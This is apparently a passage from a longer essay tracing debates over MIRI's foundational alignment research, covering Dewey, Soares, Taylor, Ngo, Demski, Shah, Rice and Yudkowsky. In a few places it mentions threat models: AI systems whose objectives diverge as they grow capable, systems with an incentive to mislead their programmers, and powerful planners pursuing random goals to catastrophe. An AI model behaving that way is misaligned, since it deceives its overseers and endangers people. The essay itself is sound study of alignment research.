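3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.

It follows that designers should understand what they are doing before they build, starting with that description. Dewey thought this case was about "unknown unknowns", and stressed that it does not depend on any particular way an AI might fail. He compared the research to basic science, where people such as Maxwell and Turing started from a sense that something lacked an explanation and found truths nobody could have predicted.

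Dewey and his colleagues had also spent more than 100 hours trying to write more detailed cases, partly in conversation with MIRI. He thought the results did not capture MIRI's views very well, and his colleagues did not find them very understandable or persuasive, so he used the simple case instead.

### Why Dewey doubted the research would help

Dewey accepted much of the case, agreeing that AIXI, an idealised agent, was an unsatisfying account of how an AI should reason and that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. But he doubted that MIRI's mathematics would describe the first advanced AI systems. He had found no example of anyone using a complete set of axioms for an AI system to predict or fix a problem in it. He thought AIXI was very close to the kind of thing MIRI wanted, yet it did not seem to have been useful for real systems. He put the chance that the research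 would apply at 25%, with a question mark after the figure.

Dewey also thought that more AI researchers would have taken up the work if it were very promising. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and Open Philanthropy's own advisers had reviewed five of MIRI's papers in 2016, and their reviews gave him the impression that the work had little potential compared with other safety research. He considered whether the lack of interest was because MIRI works outside academia and writes in an unfamiliar style. He accepted this explanation for philosophers, since he was fairly sure MIRI had made a significant advance in decision theory that few of them had adopted. He didn't accept it for AI researchers, because most reviewers had described the papers accurately and AI researchers had shown much more interest in other problems MIRI proposed.

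These two doubts left him with roughly a 20% credence that the research, if it matured and researchers did little other alignment work, would significantly help people build aligned AI. He lowered this to about 10% because he thought another approach looked better. Drawing on Christiano's work, he hoped to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and he put 75%, again with a question mark, on this kind of research being more promising. He respected MIRI's staff, some of whom were much more optimistic, and he thought it would be a mistake to put the chance that their views were closer to the truth than his as low as 1%. A 10% chance was enough for him to want the research to continue at about its existing size.

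### Soares's corrections

Soares, MIRI's executive director, replied in the comments. He thanked Dewey for a "solid summary of your views", meaning Dewey's own views. He then quoted the second and third premises and called them "a decent summary of why we prioritize HRAD [highly reliable agent design] research". This is an endorsement in the strict sense, though a lukewarm one, and he went on to change the third premise.

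In Soares's version, designers can make many early mistakes that seem small but leave a system extremely difficult to align. He compared them to a choice made in the early 1970s by the designers of the programming language C, who marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. Programs still had security holes because of it decades later. Soares did not expect that a general AI's code would need to be free of bugs or proven safe. He thought a serious design flaw would most likely keep the system from working, though it might also make the system so obviously misaligned that its developers would know not to use it. He told Dewey that a safety-conscious team would most likely fail either by not managing to build general AI or by seeing that its AI was misaligned and being unable to fix it in a reasonable time.

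That substantially changes a premise Soares had just called decent. A reader of Dewey's version would think MIRI expected a coding error alone to cause catastrophe. In Soares's version, something else must also happen, such as a developer using the system anyway or a less careful rival building advanced AI first. Neither man described this further step in the exchange.

Soares also wanted less emphasis on unknown unknowns, since MIRI often thought about kinds of failure that are easy to foresee. As an example, he wrote that MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any system that reasons realistically about the world will have to handle it, and developers need to understand broadly how a system reasons to make sure the processes inside it pursue the right objectives. MIRI was not, he wrote, picturing a concrete disaster that would follow from neglecting the topic. The example confused Dewey,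 who replied that it sounded like his own description, in which concrete failures don't decide what to work on.

MIRI's side answered that there is usually no simple match between one research problem and one failure, but that its view of likely failures still shaped all its research decisions. One such failure is a system whose objective agrees with the intended one while the system is weak but diverges from it as the system grows more capable. Another is a system with an incentive to mislead its programmers. MIRI would have had different research priorities if it had expected very different failures. Dewey was therefore right about how MIRI chose individual problems but left out the beliefs behind the choice. His basic case would support any basic science of AI equally well, so it can't explain why MIRI picked these topics.

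Soares and Dewey may also have disagreed about the conclusion. Soares thought it reasonable to say that axiomatic descriptions had not fixed real AI systems, but suggested that AIXI was a poor test because it mostly combined ideas the field already used. He had in mind theory like that of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, and hoped that a good model of logical uncertainty would help designers much as Bayesian arguments already helped in machine learning. He could not tell whether Dewey doubted the value of such theory or had misunderstood which kind Soares meant. Dewey promised to think about it and respond.

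Dewey did show elsewhere in the comments that he could tell MIRI's reasons from plausible ones it didn't hold. A reader suggested that someone might prefer MIRI's approach because they wanted to cut the risk of catastrophe to nearly zero, or wanted an AI that could help create an optimal world. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that neither played a role in MIRI's choice of research, and Dewey said this fitted his own understanding of MIRI's views. But Dewey also wrote that he had found it much easier to understand why Christiano thought his own approach was promising than to understand anything about MIRI's case more nuanced than the basic version Dewey had given. Another reader suggested that Christiano's arguments looked simpler because fewer people had criticised them and forced him to add details.

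### Taylor's account from inside MIRI

Dewey's case looks less substantial than one Taylor had written a few months earlier. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) described her post as a write-up of the key motivations for the research. The post was separate from the one in which she defined the "MIRI view", and it grew out of conversations with Soares and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt.

Taylor used "top-level" for reasoning that a system's designers understand, and distinguished it from reasoning in subsystems, which the system develops itself and the designers don't understand. For example, the designers of the Go program AlphaGo understand its search through possible moves and its training by self-play. They don't understand in the same way how its neural network comes up with moves, which may involve some prediction of what those moves will lead to.

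She then argued that the first AI systems powerful enough for a pivotal act will be good at consequentialist reasoning, such as making plans that take months to carry out. In her view, if AI development continues on its default path, this reasoning will appear in subsystems rather than at the top level, because nobody has a theory of how to do it well and theory usually lags behind practice. It will then probably come with what is in effect a random goal, and an AI with a random goal and that much power will cause a catastrophe. Taylor said MIRI's main hope was that good reasoning has a simple core that theorists can discover, so that developers can build it where they can see it.

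Dewey's premises contain almost none of this. The designers he describes make mistakes because they lack understanding, while those in Taylor's account may write everything correctly and still end up with a system containing a planner they didn't write. She described a particular failure and how it would happen, whereas Dewey thought the case for foundational research did not depend on one. The concern Soares raised in his reply to Dewey, about the processes inside a system, is much closer to Taylor's account.

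But Soares also corrected Taylor's emphasis in a comment on her post, as he said he had already done in person. He thought that good consequentialist reasoning has a short description, but he was arguing only that people who understood this core would be better able to design systems whose reasoning is transparent, not that the core would be important for making AI capable. He said he would be less worried "by a decent margin" if developers had to understand such reasoning to build a highly capable AI, since nobody could then build one blindly. Taylor replied that she had only meant the core must be somewhere in a capable system, whether or not the designers understand it. Soares found this plausible but said his argument did not depend on it.

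Taylor worked with Soares and had discussed the subject with him just before writing, yet he still felt he had to fix how she phrased one of his reasons. It would be unfair to expect a more accurate account from Dewey. Taylor also conceded that the choice of problems such as decision theory rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for explicitly. If so, Dewey's colleagues spent some of their 100 hours looking for arguments that MIRI's researchers had not yet put into words.

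### Ngo on momentum and fitness

Richard Ngo looked for a more basic belief that might make the research seem natural to the people who liked it. He coined the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018, according to Issa Rice's notes, *Something like realism about rationality*, which trace the argument that followed.

Ngo compared momentum with evolutionary fitness. Momentum has an exact theory, and physicists can write equations for it and prove things about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but no biologist can look at an organism and write a simple equation for its fitness in terms of more basic traits. Ngo did not attribute this to a lack of effort. An organism's fitness depends on its entire body, genes and environment, so a full account would have to describe all of them. A realist about rationality, in his sense, expects reasoning and intelligence to be like momentum.

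He listed nine ideas that seem natural to someone with this mindset. One is that a simple and powerful theory describes intelligence in general. Others are that there is an ideal decision theory, that general AI will very likely be an "agent", and that a given body of evidence fixes how strongly one should believe a claim, even for a reasoner with limited computing power. He included moral ideas too, such as that some kinds of moral reasoning are simply correct, as in mathematics. The essay came out of a conversation in which Ngo said it was fine for people's moral preferences to contain some contradictions. His friend replied that this was like having an intuition that 51 is prime and adopting it as an axiom. (51 is 3 times 17.)

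Ngo did not say that all nine ideas were false, and he described the essay as a vague gesture at vague intuitions. He attributed the mindset to the rationalist community around LessWrong, and said only that his scepticism about it was closely tied to his scepticism about foundational research. He never claimed that MIRI's staff had given the mindset as their reason for doing that research. Readers took the essay as an account of what divided MIRI from its critics, and MIRI's researchers answered it as one.

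Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who was a MIRI research associate but not on its staff, defended most of what Ngo had criticised. She argued that he had compared the wrong things. A particular animal is complicated because it is one arbitrary organism among all the possible ones, she said, but biologists can still have a mathematical theory of evolution in general. In the same way, she thought human brains may be messy while intelligence in general has a fairly simple theory. Ngo replied that a theory of evolution doesn't help anyone build a better bird. Kosoy answered that cryptography looked like a messy craft until theorists showed that the security of many different codes rests on a small number of mathematical conjectures.

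### Demski's review

In 2020 Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher and co-author of *Embedded Agency*, reviewed Ngo's essay and wrote that he hadn't liked it. Ngo addressed him by his first name in reply. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) quotes from the same discussion and names Demski as a MIRI researcher.

Demski thought people had valued the essay because it seemed to identify a crux, a belief that would change someone's mind on the question in dispute if it changed. He said it was not his crux, because becoming strongly anti-realist about rationality would not much change his view of how important MIRI's research was. He called the essay "a straw-man of the view it's trying to point at". He also thought that he and the people around MIRI were closer to believing that rationality is like fitness, which biologists study without worrying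 much about how exact a concept it is. He saw no reason to treat rationality differently. In his version of the analogy, MIRI was telling biologists that they should want to invent the theory of evolution, and its critics were saying that biologists could do without it.

Demski suggested that the misreading might have come from his belief that people would eventually understand rationality well enough to build an agent from scratch. That sounds like a belief in an exact theory, so someone who heard it could easily assume that he also expected exact models for predicting an agent's behavior. But he cared about predicting roughly what an agent would do, and he expected only approximate models for that.

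Ngo replied that he had conflated two projects, finding out how intelligence works in practice and finding out what it is, and had wrongly supposed that MIRI was attempting the first. He narrowed his disagreement to whether intelligence is still well defined in the limit of a perfectly rational agent. He thought MIRI mostly studied that limit, and he doubted that intelligence was well defined there, just as "perfect fitness" makes little sense. He later added a note to the essay saying that this reply better summarized what he had meant.

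Demski accepted only part of the new version. He shared some of Ngo's doubts about perfect rationality and had been working on them himself, but he strongly disagreed that MIRI's research was about the limit. Work on logical uncertainty deals with reasoners that have limited computing power, and he described the whole programme as an attempt to fit decision theory's ideal agent into the physical world. Ngo still doubted that this was a promising place to start. By then they disagreed more about the research itself than about what MIRI believed.

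### Shah's biologists

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher outside MIRI, thought Demski's analogy made his case too easy. It used the theory of evolution, which includes natural selection and genetics and so has exact mathematics and many uses, but the discussion had been about fitness. In Shah's version, the critics agree that what makes animals fit is a fascinating question, but think a biologist who wants to find out how antidepressants work would do better to study what happens when an animal takes one. Shah could think of little that anyone had built with a theory of fitness, whereas people had used physics to build rockets and satellite navigation.

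He also broke MIRI's position into three claims:

- Researchers can learn more about ideal agents than they already know.
- This knowledge will let people build AI systems that they understand better than present ones.
- It will arrive in time to affect real systems.

Shah agreed with the first claim, somewhat agreed with the second and rejected the third. The best argument he could find for the whole position relied on realism about rationality, and he asked Demski for one that didn't. Demski replied that he was also pessimistic about the third claim, but he was even more pessimistic about making AI safe without such understanding, so he worked as though the claim were true. He also thought he was best suited to this kind of work.

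Shah then tried to restate the disagreement without the word "realism". People build complicated things in layers, and each layer has to be reliable enough that those working above it can forget about it. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can assume that the answer will be the sum, while a C programmer has to remember that a number may grow too large for the space allotted to it. Engineers built search engines on top of logic gates in this way, though nobody could explain a search engine in terms of gates. Shah thought a vague theory supports few conclusions beyond those about things directly related to it. He asked whether there is a theory of rationality precise enough to build such layers on. He guessed not, and guessed that Demski would say yes.

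Demski liked this version and agreed that it was the crux. It is closer to Ngo's than the straw man charge suggests, since both concern how exact a theory of rationality can be. Demski had also conceded to Shah that he believed something "kind of like" rationality realism. Ngo's essay had pointed roughly in the right direction, but finding wording that both sides would accept took a long exchange with a MIRI researcher.

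### How far Demski speaks for his colleagues

If someone rejects a premise but still values the research, a summary that gives the premise as their reason attributes someone else's argument to them. If they accept the premise but would value the research without it, the premise may be one of several reasons. Demski's review put him mostly in the first group. After his concession to Shah, he belongs there only with respect to Ngo's wording of the premise.

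He also wrote that anyone who thinks realism is their crux is probably mistaken, but this claim about other people deserves less weight than what he said about himself. Daniel Filan, who had interned at MIRI but did not work there, wrote in the same discussion that he expected a theory of rationality about as neat as electromagnetism, and that he would be less interested in some of this mathematics if he stopped expecting one. He later marked the comment as no longer endorsed. Kosoy, who was more closely affiliated with MIRI, said that in some sense she did accept the comparison with momentum.

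What MIRI's staff said in 2017 fits Ngo's account better than Demski's review does. Taylor said the main hope was a simple core of good reasoning that theorists could discover, and Soares thought such reasoning had a short description. Both come close to the first idea on Ngo's list, although a theory can be short without yielding exact predictions. Rice and Manheim also quote Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2006 that success in building general AI would take enough mastery of rationality "to build a complete working rationalist out of toothpicks and rubber bands". He was writing about AI research in general, not safety, so the line is weak evidence of why he later backed MIRI's research. However, Demski told Shah that some people seemed even less realist than he was.

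Rice guesses in the notes that MIRI's staff would respond to Shah's argument differently, with Demski saying that an exact theory is possible and Soares and Yudkowsky saying that an inexact one is useful enough. Nobody at MIRI confirmed this, but the guess fits Soares's reply to Dewey. There, Soares compared what he wanted to the help that Bayesian arguments already give in machine learning, which is a much less demanding standard than Shah's layers.

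Demski carried on despite his doubts because he saw little hope without this kind of understanding. The same reason had appeared in Dewey's post three years earlier. Dewey reported that Soares and Yudkowsky knew of no other approach that would make the research unnecessary, and he suspected that his real disagreement with MIRI might be over how feasible the alternatives were. He didn't include this reason in his three premises. It is a judgement about everyone else's research, and it doesn't require rationality to be like momentum or like fitness.

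## Rice's division of the argument for foundational research into several cases

By 2020, Dewey, Ngo and Shah had all doubted the value of MIRI's foundational research, but for different reasons. Ngo doubted that an exact theory of rationality exists, while Dewey doubted that anyone could apply such a theory to a real AI system. Issa Rice, who keeps a public wiki of notes on AI safety debates, thought the research was hard to discuss partly because nobody was sure what the disagreement was about.

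In *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (June 2020), Rice described three possible "worlds" rather than attributing a single reason to MIRI. Each world has its own case for foundational research, objections to that case, and resulting cruxes. In each, that case is the one that most resonates with people at MIRI and the one that critics of the research disagree with. Rice made clear that he was guessing at what MIRI believed, not giving his own opinion.

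Rice considered only the strong claim that foundational research is the most important technical work in alignment and that neglecting it would be disastrous. He set aside the weaker claim that it is interesting and adds some value. The critics in his account think other work, such as aligning machine learning systems directly, is significantly more promising.

### Precise and imprecise theories

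Rice sorted the cases partly by how precise a theory each one needs. Shah had argued that people can use an imprecise theory to build things one level above it, but rarely two or more levels above. Rice based his definitions on this claim, calling a theory precise if it scales to two or more levels and imprecise if it scales to one at most.

The levels can be layers of abstraction, like those between logic gates and a search engine. They can also be the steps between a theory and the result someone wants from it, which Rice called levels of indirection. Shah understood MIRI's plan to have two such steps. MIRI's theory would change how developers do machine learning, and this would change the general AI they eventually built.

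Even without its mathematics, the theory of evolution explains why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective. The drugs kill the susceptible bacteria, and the resistant ones multiply. That conclusion is only one level above the theory, because it is still about organisms evolving. Rice and Manheim later gave an example from economics with more levels. An economist might start from what individuals want and work out how they trade, how whole markets settle, total supply and demand, and finally inflation and recessions. If each step is reliable enough to support the next, the theory of individual preferences counts as precise. Economists tried to connect these levels in the mid-20th century, and Rice and Manheim leave open how far those economists succeeded. Rice's 2020 post had listed economics among the imprecise subjects, so it can be hard to tell whether a theory meets the definition.

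Shah also claimed, with weak confidence, that real general AI is at least two levels above MIRI's theories and that these theories will always be imprecise. If he is right about both, and about what imprecise theories can support, MIRI's theories will be of little use to people building general AI. Defenders of the research have to reject at least one of these claims, and which one they reject depends on what they hope the research will produce.

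### World 1: becoming less confused

In the first world, MIRI does the research to become less confused about subjects such as logical uncertainty and counterfactual reasoning (reasoning about what would happen if one acted differently). The research would help developers predict, notice and fix safety problems. Without it, they would probably fail at alignment because they would not deeply understand how their systems reason. The final theory can be imprecise, or there may be none.

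MIRI calls this deconfusion. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, defined it as being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He wrote that at ten he could not see how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, or what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides of the equation. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity too. Later mathematicians worked out the concepts, and by twenty Soares had learned them and could think about infinity coherently. He thought arguments about AI risk had become less confused in the same way, since in 1998 even serious people said things like "we could just unplug it".

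Soares wrote that the research was meant to give future developers a clear understanding of the problem, rather than solutions that directly tell people how to build an aligned AI. He worried that developers could build general AI without that understanding, just as evolution produced human brains without any. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but people pursue things like ice cream and use birth control. To avoid a similar result, developers would have to know how to aim a powerful system at a chosen task, but Soares said he could not explain "aiming" or "optimization" without risking nonsense.

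One of his examples was the idea that some dangers begin only when an AI reasons about the real world, unlike a program that plays Go, which considers only the board. This distinction is hard to make precise. One could say that a dangerous system contains a small model of the whole of reality, but ancient hunter-gatherers reasoned well in general while picturing a forest full of spirits, and Soares could not say exactly why their picture counts as a model of reality when a chessboard does not.

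He also said that the full idea of deconfusion was hard to convey. He quoted Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, who wrote that without the concept MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane". Yet he thought that people could easily pass on the results of deconfusion once they had them. Michael Faraday needed hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams to convey his intuitions about electromagnetism, and James Clerk Maxwell read them and expressed the intuitions in three lines. If MIRI was at Faraday's stage, outsiders would struggle to state its reasons until the research succeeded, and their failures would be weak evidence that they had read carelessly.

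Rice thought MIRI might be in World 1 mainly because its staff often said things like this. Yudkowsky had written that the techniques people can use in a safe AI will probably have "very simple cores" that take three paragraphs to explain. Demski had written that he did not believe in a true rationality or a true decision theory, but that AI safety seemed fairly hopeless while people were so confused about the things those words describe. Rice also noticed that some of Soares's examples of deconfusion, such as the remark about unplugging an AI, involve no mathematics. But MIRI's staff said different things elsewhere, so he was not confident.

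Critics can reject this case by arguing, as Shah did, that an imprecise theory is not enough to help. They can also argue that other research would clear up the confusion better, in which case the real disagreement may be about that research.

### World 2: building an agent from the ground up

In the second world, MIRI wants a theory of rationality so precise that someone could use it to build an agent from scratch and be confident that it was aligned. Rice meant that people would learn from the theory how rational agents work, and could then predict roughly, though not exactly, what other systems such as machine learning systems would do.

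Rice based this mainly on Demski's comments about Ngo's "realism about rationality" essay, and on Shah's reading of MIRI. He also pointed out that MIRI's staff sometimes cited the work of Turing, Shannon and Maxwell as precedents, and that those theories are precise. Earlier evidence comes from the 2013 strategy conversation transcribed by Open Philanthropy, in which Muehlhauser described Yudkowsky's aim as building systems to be safe from the ground up. He offered autopilot software as an imperfect analogy, since its engineers choose a design that lets them guarantee limits on its behavior, even though other designs would take less effort.

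A critic can say either that nobody will find such a theory or that having one would not help. Shah took the first position, and Rice thought Christiano did too, because Christiano expected the details of good reasoning to be messy. Rice thought Dewey took the second position.

### World 3: predicting any agent

In World 3, the theory has to work on any agent, including one that developers trained without understanding it. Rice used logical quantifiers to explain how this differs from World 2. P(x) means that people can satisfactorily understand and predict how the AI system x will act. In World 2, researchers need a theory that makes P(x) true for at least one system, which they are free to design, while in World 3 they need a theory that makes P(x) true for every system.

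Rice mostly did not think MIRI was in World 3. He included it because critics, possibly including Dewey, might think it was, and because Demski had said he could see how Ngo might mistake a claim about building agents for one about predicting them. Rice said he might have misunderstood Demski's distinction.

Rice's method is most useful here. If he had described only the worlds he found likely, a critic attacking World 3 would have had no way to learn that MIRI did not hold that view.

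### Combining the cases

Rice then combined the cases into one logical statement, A and (B or (C and D) or E), where the letters stand for these claims:

- A: work on making machine learning systems safe is not promising.
- B: even an imprecise theory of rationality helps people align general AI.
- C: researchers can find a precise theory of rationality.
- D: people can use a precise theory to help align general AI.
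- E: researchers can find a precise theory that predicts the behaviour of any agent.

Two people who both accept A and B have nothing left to argue about, since the whole statement is then true. But if they agree that A and C are true and that B and D are false, whether the statement is true depends on E. In the worst case, they have to discuss all five.

Claim A matters most for attributing reasons to MIRI. Every case depends on it, though Dewey had left it out of his three premises. Anyone who rejects A can reject the strong case for foundational research without having an opinion about theories of rationality.

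One reader of *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* thought that all three worlds approached the question in the wrong order. The reader suggested first estimating what research the AI field will have finished by the time it builds general AI, then identifying the smallest addition that would make an aligned one possible. Someone might favour foundational research because it is likely to be part of that addition and few others are doing it, without expecting it to produce a theory for building an agent.

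### Bensinger's answer

Rice asked supporters of the research to say which world they were in, or that more than one applied. Rob Bensinger, the only MIRI employee among the commenters who used their own names, wrote that Worlds 1 and 2 sounded "approximately right" to him, and that World 3 did not seem achievable in the critical period when general AI is new.

He then gave his own version, in which people can use mathematics to understand reasoning better. This will probably also improve their informal descriptions of reasoning and show them that some of their high-level concepts were wrong. The mathematics belongs to World 2, but he hoped for better informal concepts, as in World 1. He did not mention building an agent from the ground up, so his version is somewhat closer to World 1.

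This is a weak endorsement by a member of MIRI's staff. Bensinger said he had not shown his wording to any MIRI researchers, and that they had different ideas about how the world was most likely to get an aligned general AI. Accepting two cases out of three is also easier than accepting a single case as the reason for foundational research. Bensinger also said that people who are still confused generally find it hard to say what becoming less confused will look like, which is another reason for the vagueness that critics complained about.

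### Responses from outside MIRI

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher outside MIRI, said World 3 described what he was mainly working towards. He expected it to succeed, though he thought the research would deserve top priority even without it. He later explained that he meant "predictive" in the sense that statistical mechanics is predictive. Physicists could in principle calculate everything from quantum mechanics, but in practice they need statistical mechanics to predict much of interest. No one at MIRI claimed World 3 as their own position.

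Ngo placed himself in World 1, which is surprising for a critic. He was very excited about deconfusion and about imprecise theories of intelligence, but doubted that precise mathematical research was the way to reach them, and wanted the work to draw more on cognitive science. More than once, he had criticised the research and later realised that his criticism did not address a crux for the people doing it. He attributed this partly to the lack of a clear statement of MIRI's case, which critics had to work out before they could answer it.

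Shah's reply was the firmest confirmation Rice received. He drafted a summary of the post for his newsletter and said he had little to add because the post already contained his opinions, so Rice had evidently described the critic's side well. Shah's one qualification was that he would not reject everything in World 1. In his view, clearing up the idea that people could simply unplug an AI is directly about AI safety, so it is only one level away from real systems. He thought MIRI's current research was further away.

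Vanessa Kosoy, a MIRI research associate, preferred to classify the work by how strong a guarantee of safety it could provide. The strongest plan would produce a formal definition of alignment, a practical algorithm, and a proof or other solid evidence that the algorithm is aligned. In a weaker plan, researchers would prove that an impractical algorithm is aligned and argue informally that a practical one resembles it closely enough. She compared the two algorithms to Q-learning, which learns from rewards and provably converges, and deep Q-learning, a practical version designed by analogy that had no known guarantee. The weakest plan would produce rigorous models of every way an AI could fail and informal arguments that a particular algorithm avoids them. She thought World 3 was too ambitious because analysing arbitrary programs is almost always intractable.

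Shah was more optimistic about Kosoy's plans than about MIRI's research, because her plans were all about the AI system that people will eventually build. As far as he could tell, MIRI's research did not contribute directly to any of those plans, and could help only if a better understanding of reasoning later helped someone carry one out. Kosoy answered that MIRI's topics were related to her own programme. She said that human values are probably "embedded" to some extent, and that an AI may need counterfactuals to translate what a user knows into its own terms. She was defending the topics from her own point of view, so her answer doesn't tell us why MIRI had chosen them.

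David Manheim, who later worked with Rice, liked the post but objected to its definition of precision. He argued that a theory loses predictive power with every level of abstraction, however exact it is at the start. Physicists can move from quantum theory to Newton's laws because they know how much accuracy they lose. Behavioural economists cannot say how wrong their models are, so they cannot build much on them. The older model of perfectly rational people is also wrong, he wrote, but economists can at least begin to measure by how much.

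If Manheim is right, a rough theory with measurable errors could be more useful than Shah allowed, and the distinction between Worlds 1 and 2 matters less. Bensinger's answer drew on both, which suggests that MIRI's staff may not have made that distinction either.

### Rice and Manheim's paper

In 2022 Rice and Manheim turned the post into a paper with four arguments:

- Incidental utility: the research produces some value for AI safety.
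- Deconfusion: people have no hope of aligning advanced AI unless they become less confused about agency, and the research will help them do so.
- Precise specification: researchers can find a theory exact enough to build an agent from, and alignment depends on having one.
- Prediction: researchers can find a theory that lets them analyse any AI system, and alignment depends on having one.

The first case is the weaker claim that Rice had set aside in 2020. As an example, they cite Wei Dai, who argued that work on decision theory helps people understand how AI systems with flawed decision procedures might fail. Dai also worried that such research could speed up AI in general, and gave this as a reason for stopping.

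Rice and Manheim treat precise specification and prediction as special cases of deconfusion, so anyone who accepts either of them also accepts deconfusion. They quote Yudkowsky, Bensinger, Demski and Soares in support of deconfusion. For precise specification, they cite only Demski's belief that people will one day be able to build agents from the ground up, and they note that he was not necessarily working towards this. They found no MIRI researcher who had argued for prediction. Deconfusion is therefore the only one of the paper's four arguments that they clearly show MIRI's staff giving as their reason for the research.

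They kept the definition of precision by levels that Manheim had criticised, but allowed that theories can be more or less precise. They thank Bensinger, Shah, Wentworth and two others for comments on a draft. Of the five, only Bensinger was on MIRI's staff, and they do not report what he told them or whether he agreed with the final version. The acknowledgement is weak evidence of endorsement, since people often comment on drafts they disagree with.

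### MIRI staff on deconfusion after 2020

Bensinger took a clearer position in 2021, in comments on adamShimi's *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021). adamShimi, an alignment researcher outside MIRI, had the impression that MIRI wanted to turn every philosophical problem related to alignment into mathematics and then implement the result. Bensinger replied that the research "has always been about deconfusion", not about writing down a perfectly aligned AI from scratch. He agreed that MIRI had done "a terrible job of articulating this".

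Bensinger said that MIRI's researchers had tried to sketch how to align a general AI and had immediately run into "dumb issues" with self-reference and counterfactuals. They wanted to deal with these quickly and go back to the sketch. What he called the basic case was that people are confused about optimisation, reasoning and decision-making, and that if they were less confused, they might find it easier to steer towards kinds of AI whose thinking developers can inspect and keep to the intended problem. Those designs would not look like decision theory. But he thought people confused about decision theory were in a similar position to someone who is confused about whether a computer could play chess even in principle, and who therefore isn't ready to find a good design for a chess program.

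That is World 1 almost exactly. It does not flatly contradict what Bensinger wrote in 2020, since someone can want a precise theory in order to learn from it without planning to build an AI from it. But a reader of the 2020 comment would have given World 2 about equal weight, unlike a reader of the 2021 comments. The word "always" is also doubtful, because Muehlhauser's remark about autopilots is evidence against it for 2013, when the programme was new. Soares's update does support it for 2018, and in 2022 he again stressed concepts, writing in *A note about differential technological development* that learning to aim general AI reliably would plausibly take a lot of work that researchers can't do in parallel.

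Deconfusion also doesn't explain why MIRI picked these topics, which was a weakness of Dewey's basic case too. *We are confused about agency*, a later forum post, objects that people who want to solve AI safety should focus on the confusions that seem relevant to it, such as how to design a learning algorithm whose knowledge people can read. Bensinger's story about the sketch partly answers this objection by explaining where the topics came from.

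Listing several cases made it less likely that Rice would attribute a reason to MIRI that nobody there held, but it could not show which reason had persuaded anyone. The number of cases also depends on how finely one divides the argument. On his wiki page *List of success criteria for HRAD work*, Rice collected seventeen ways people had said the research might be useful and noted that most of them were correlated. In *Goalpost for usefulness of HRAD work*, he observed that MIRI judged the research by an easier standard than Dewey did. MIRI counted a better understanding as progress, while Dewey asked whether the research's formalisms would describe early advanced AI systems.

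The reason MIRI gave for turning away from foundational research was a shortage of time, which none of Rice's five claims covers. Bensinger wrote in 2021 that MIRI had begun to diversify mainly because it expected general AI sooner, though it still thought further progress on the old problems would be useful. According to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), MIRI later moved away from the area because it had become more pessimistic about getting significant results in time. A MIRI researcher could therefore have accepted all five claims and still stopped doing the work.

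## Ngo's 2021 summaries and Yudkowsky's corrections to them

In September 2021, Ngo questioned Yudkowsky for hours, summarized what he had understood, and got corrections within a day or two, whereas Rice had to guess what MIRI's staff believed and wait for one of them to comment. Ngo did this repeatedly over three weeks, so the exchange is a good test of whether repeated correction turns an outsider's summary into one its subject accepts.

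Ngo and Yudkowsky talked on Discord on 5, 8 and 14 September, with Soares moderating. The log they later published includes the shared documents in which Ngo summarised the sessions, with other people's comments. Ngo knew the subject well, though Demski had called his 2018 essay a straw man of the view it discussed.

Ngo first restated Yudkowsky's position nearly an hour and a half into the discussion. He summarized it as the view that doing mathematics, doing alignment research and taking over the world are fundamentally similar, and that AI systems that are very good at them will need goal-oriented reasoning. Yudkowsky replied that much of his concern was about what happens first, "not about what can be done in principle", a point he repeated in many of his later corrections. Ngo then offered to limit the claim to what is plausible for machine learning techniques.

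### Three versions of one sentence

Ngo shared his first written summary on 8 September. According to it, Yudkowsky thought that whoever builds general AI first must align it to some extent, not scale it up past the point where their alignment techniques fail, and use it for a pivotal act that stops others from scaling AI past that point. Ngo then wrote that "our alignment techniques will not be good enough".

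Yudkowsky replied that the techniques are "not presently on course to be good enough, missing by not a little". He said that Ngo's wording amounted to "lying down and dying". His version made the shortfall larger and no longer treated it as inevitable. Ngo adopted only the first change, writing that the techniques "will be very far from adequate".

The next day Yudkowsky said this had the same problem. He said he was forecasting what would happen if people kept doing roughly what they were doing, in which case they seemed "well over an order of magnitude away from surviving" unless a miracle occurred. Ngo asked on 10 September whether adding "on our current trajectory" would fix the sentence, and Yudkowsky said yes.

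Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed on the sentence in two days. The correction was worth making because a reader of Ngo's first version would think Yudkowsky believed that nothing people did could matter. MIRI's later essay *The Problem* puts a similar condition on its forecast of extinction.

Yudkowsky also objected to Ngo's statement that there is a deep connection between solving intellectual problems and taking over the world. He said that intellectual problems "aren't special in this way", and that by default the same connection holds for chipping flint handaxes, if someone learns to do it in a very general way. He allowed that people might be able to break the connection, but said they would have to finish the work needed to do so before easier methods destroyed the world. Later that day, in the second conversation, he argued that evolution rewarded human ancestors for making handaxes and outwitting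 one another, and that the brains this produced could also build nuclear power plants.

Ngo had a good reason for his wording, since his summary closely followed Yudkowsky's own answer. On 5 September Ngo had suggested that an AI would be less dangerous if it worked on "solving intellectual problems" rather than "achieving outcomes in the world", so Yudkowsky talked about intellectual problems in his answer. Without that context, the answer looked like a theory about intellectual work in particular. The published document shows no change to Ngo's sentence.

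At the start of the second conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had read the summary and roughly endorsed it. Yudkowsky neither endorsed nor rejected it. He said he had made "a couple of comments about phrasings", then turned to how hard it is to teach general points by talking at people. At the end of the session, Ngo asked whether he could summarise the discussion for some people he knew. Soares said this was fine, but advised him to label the result as a summary and not to say that Yudkowsky had endorsed it. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, adding that he was a bit worried about the summariser's biases.

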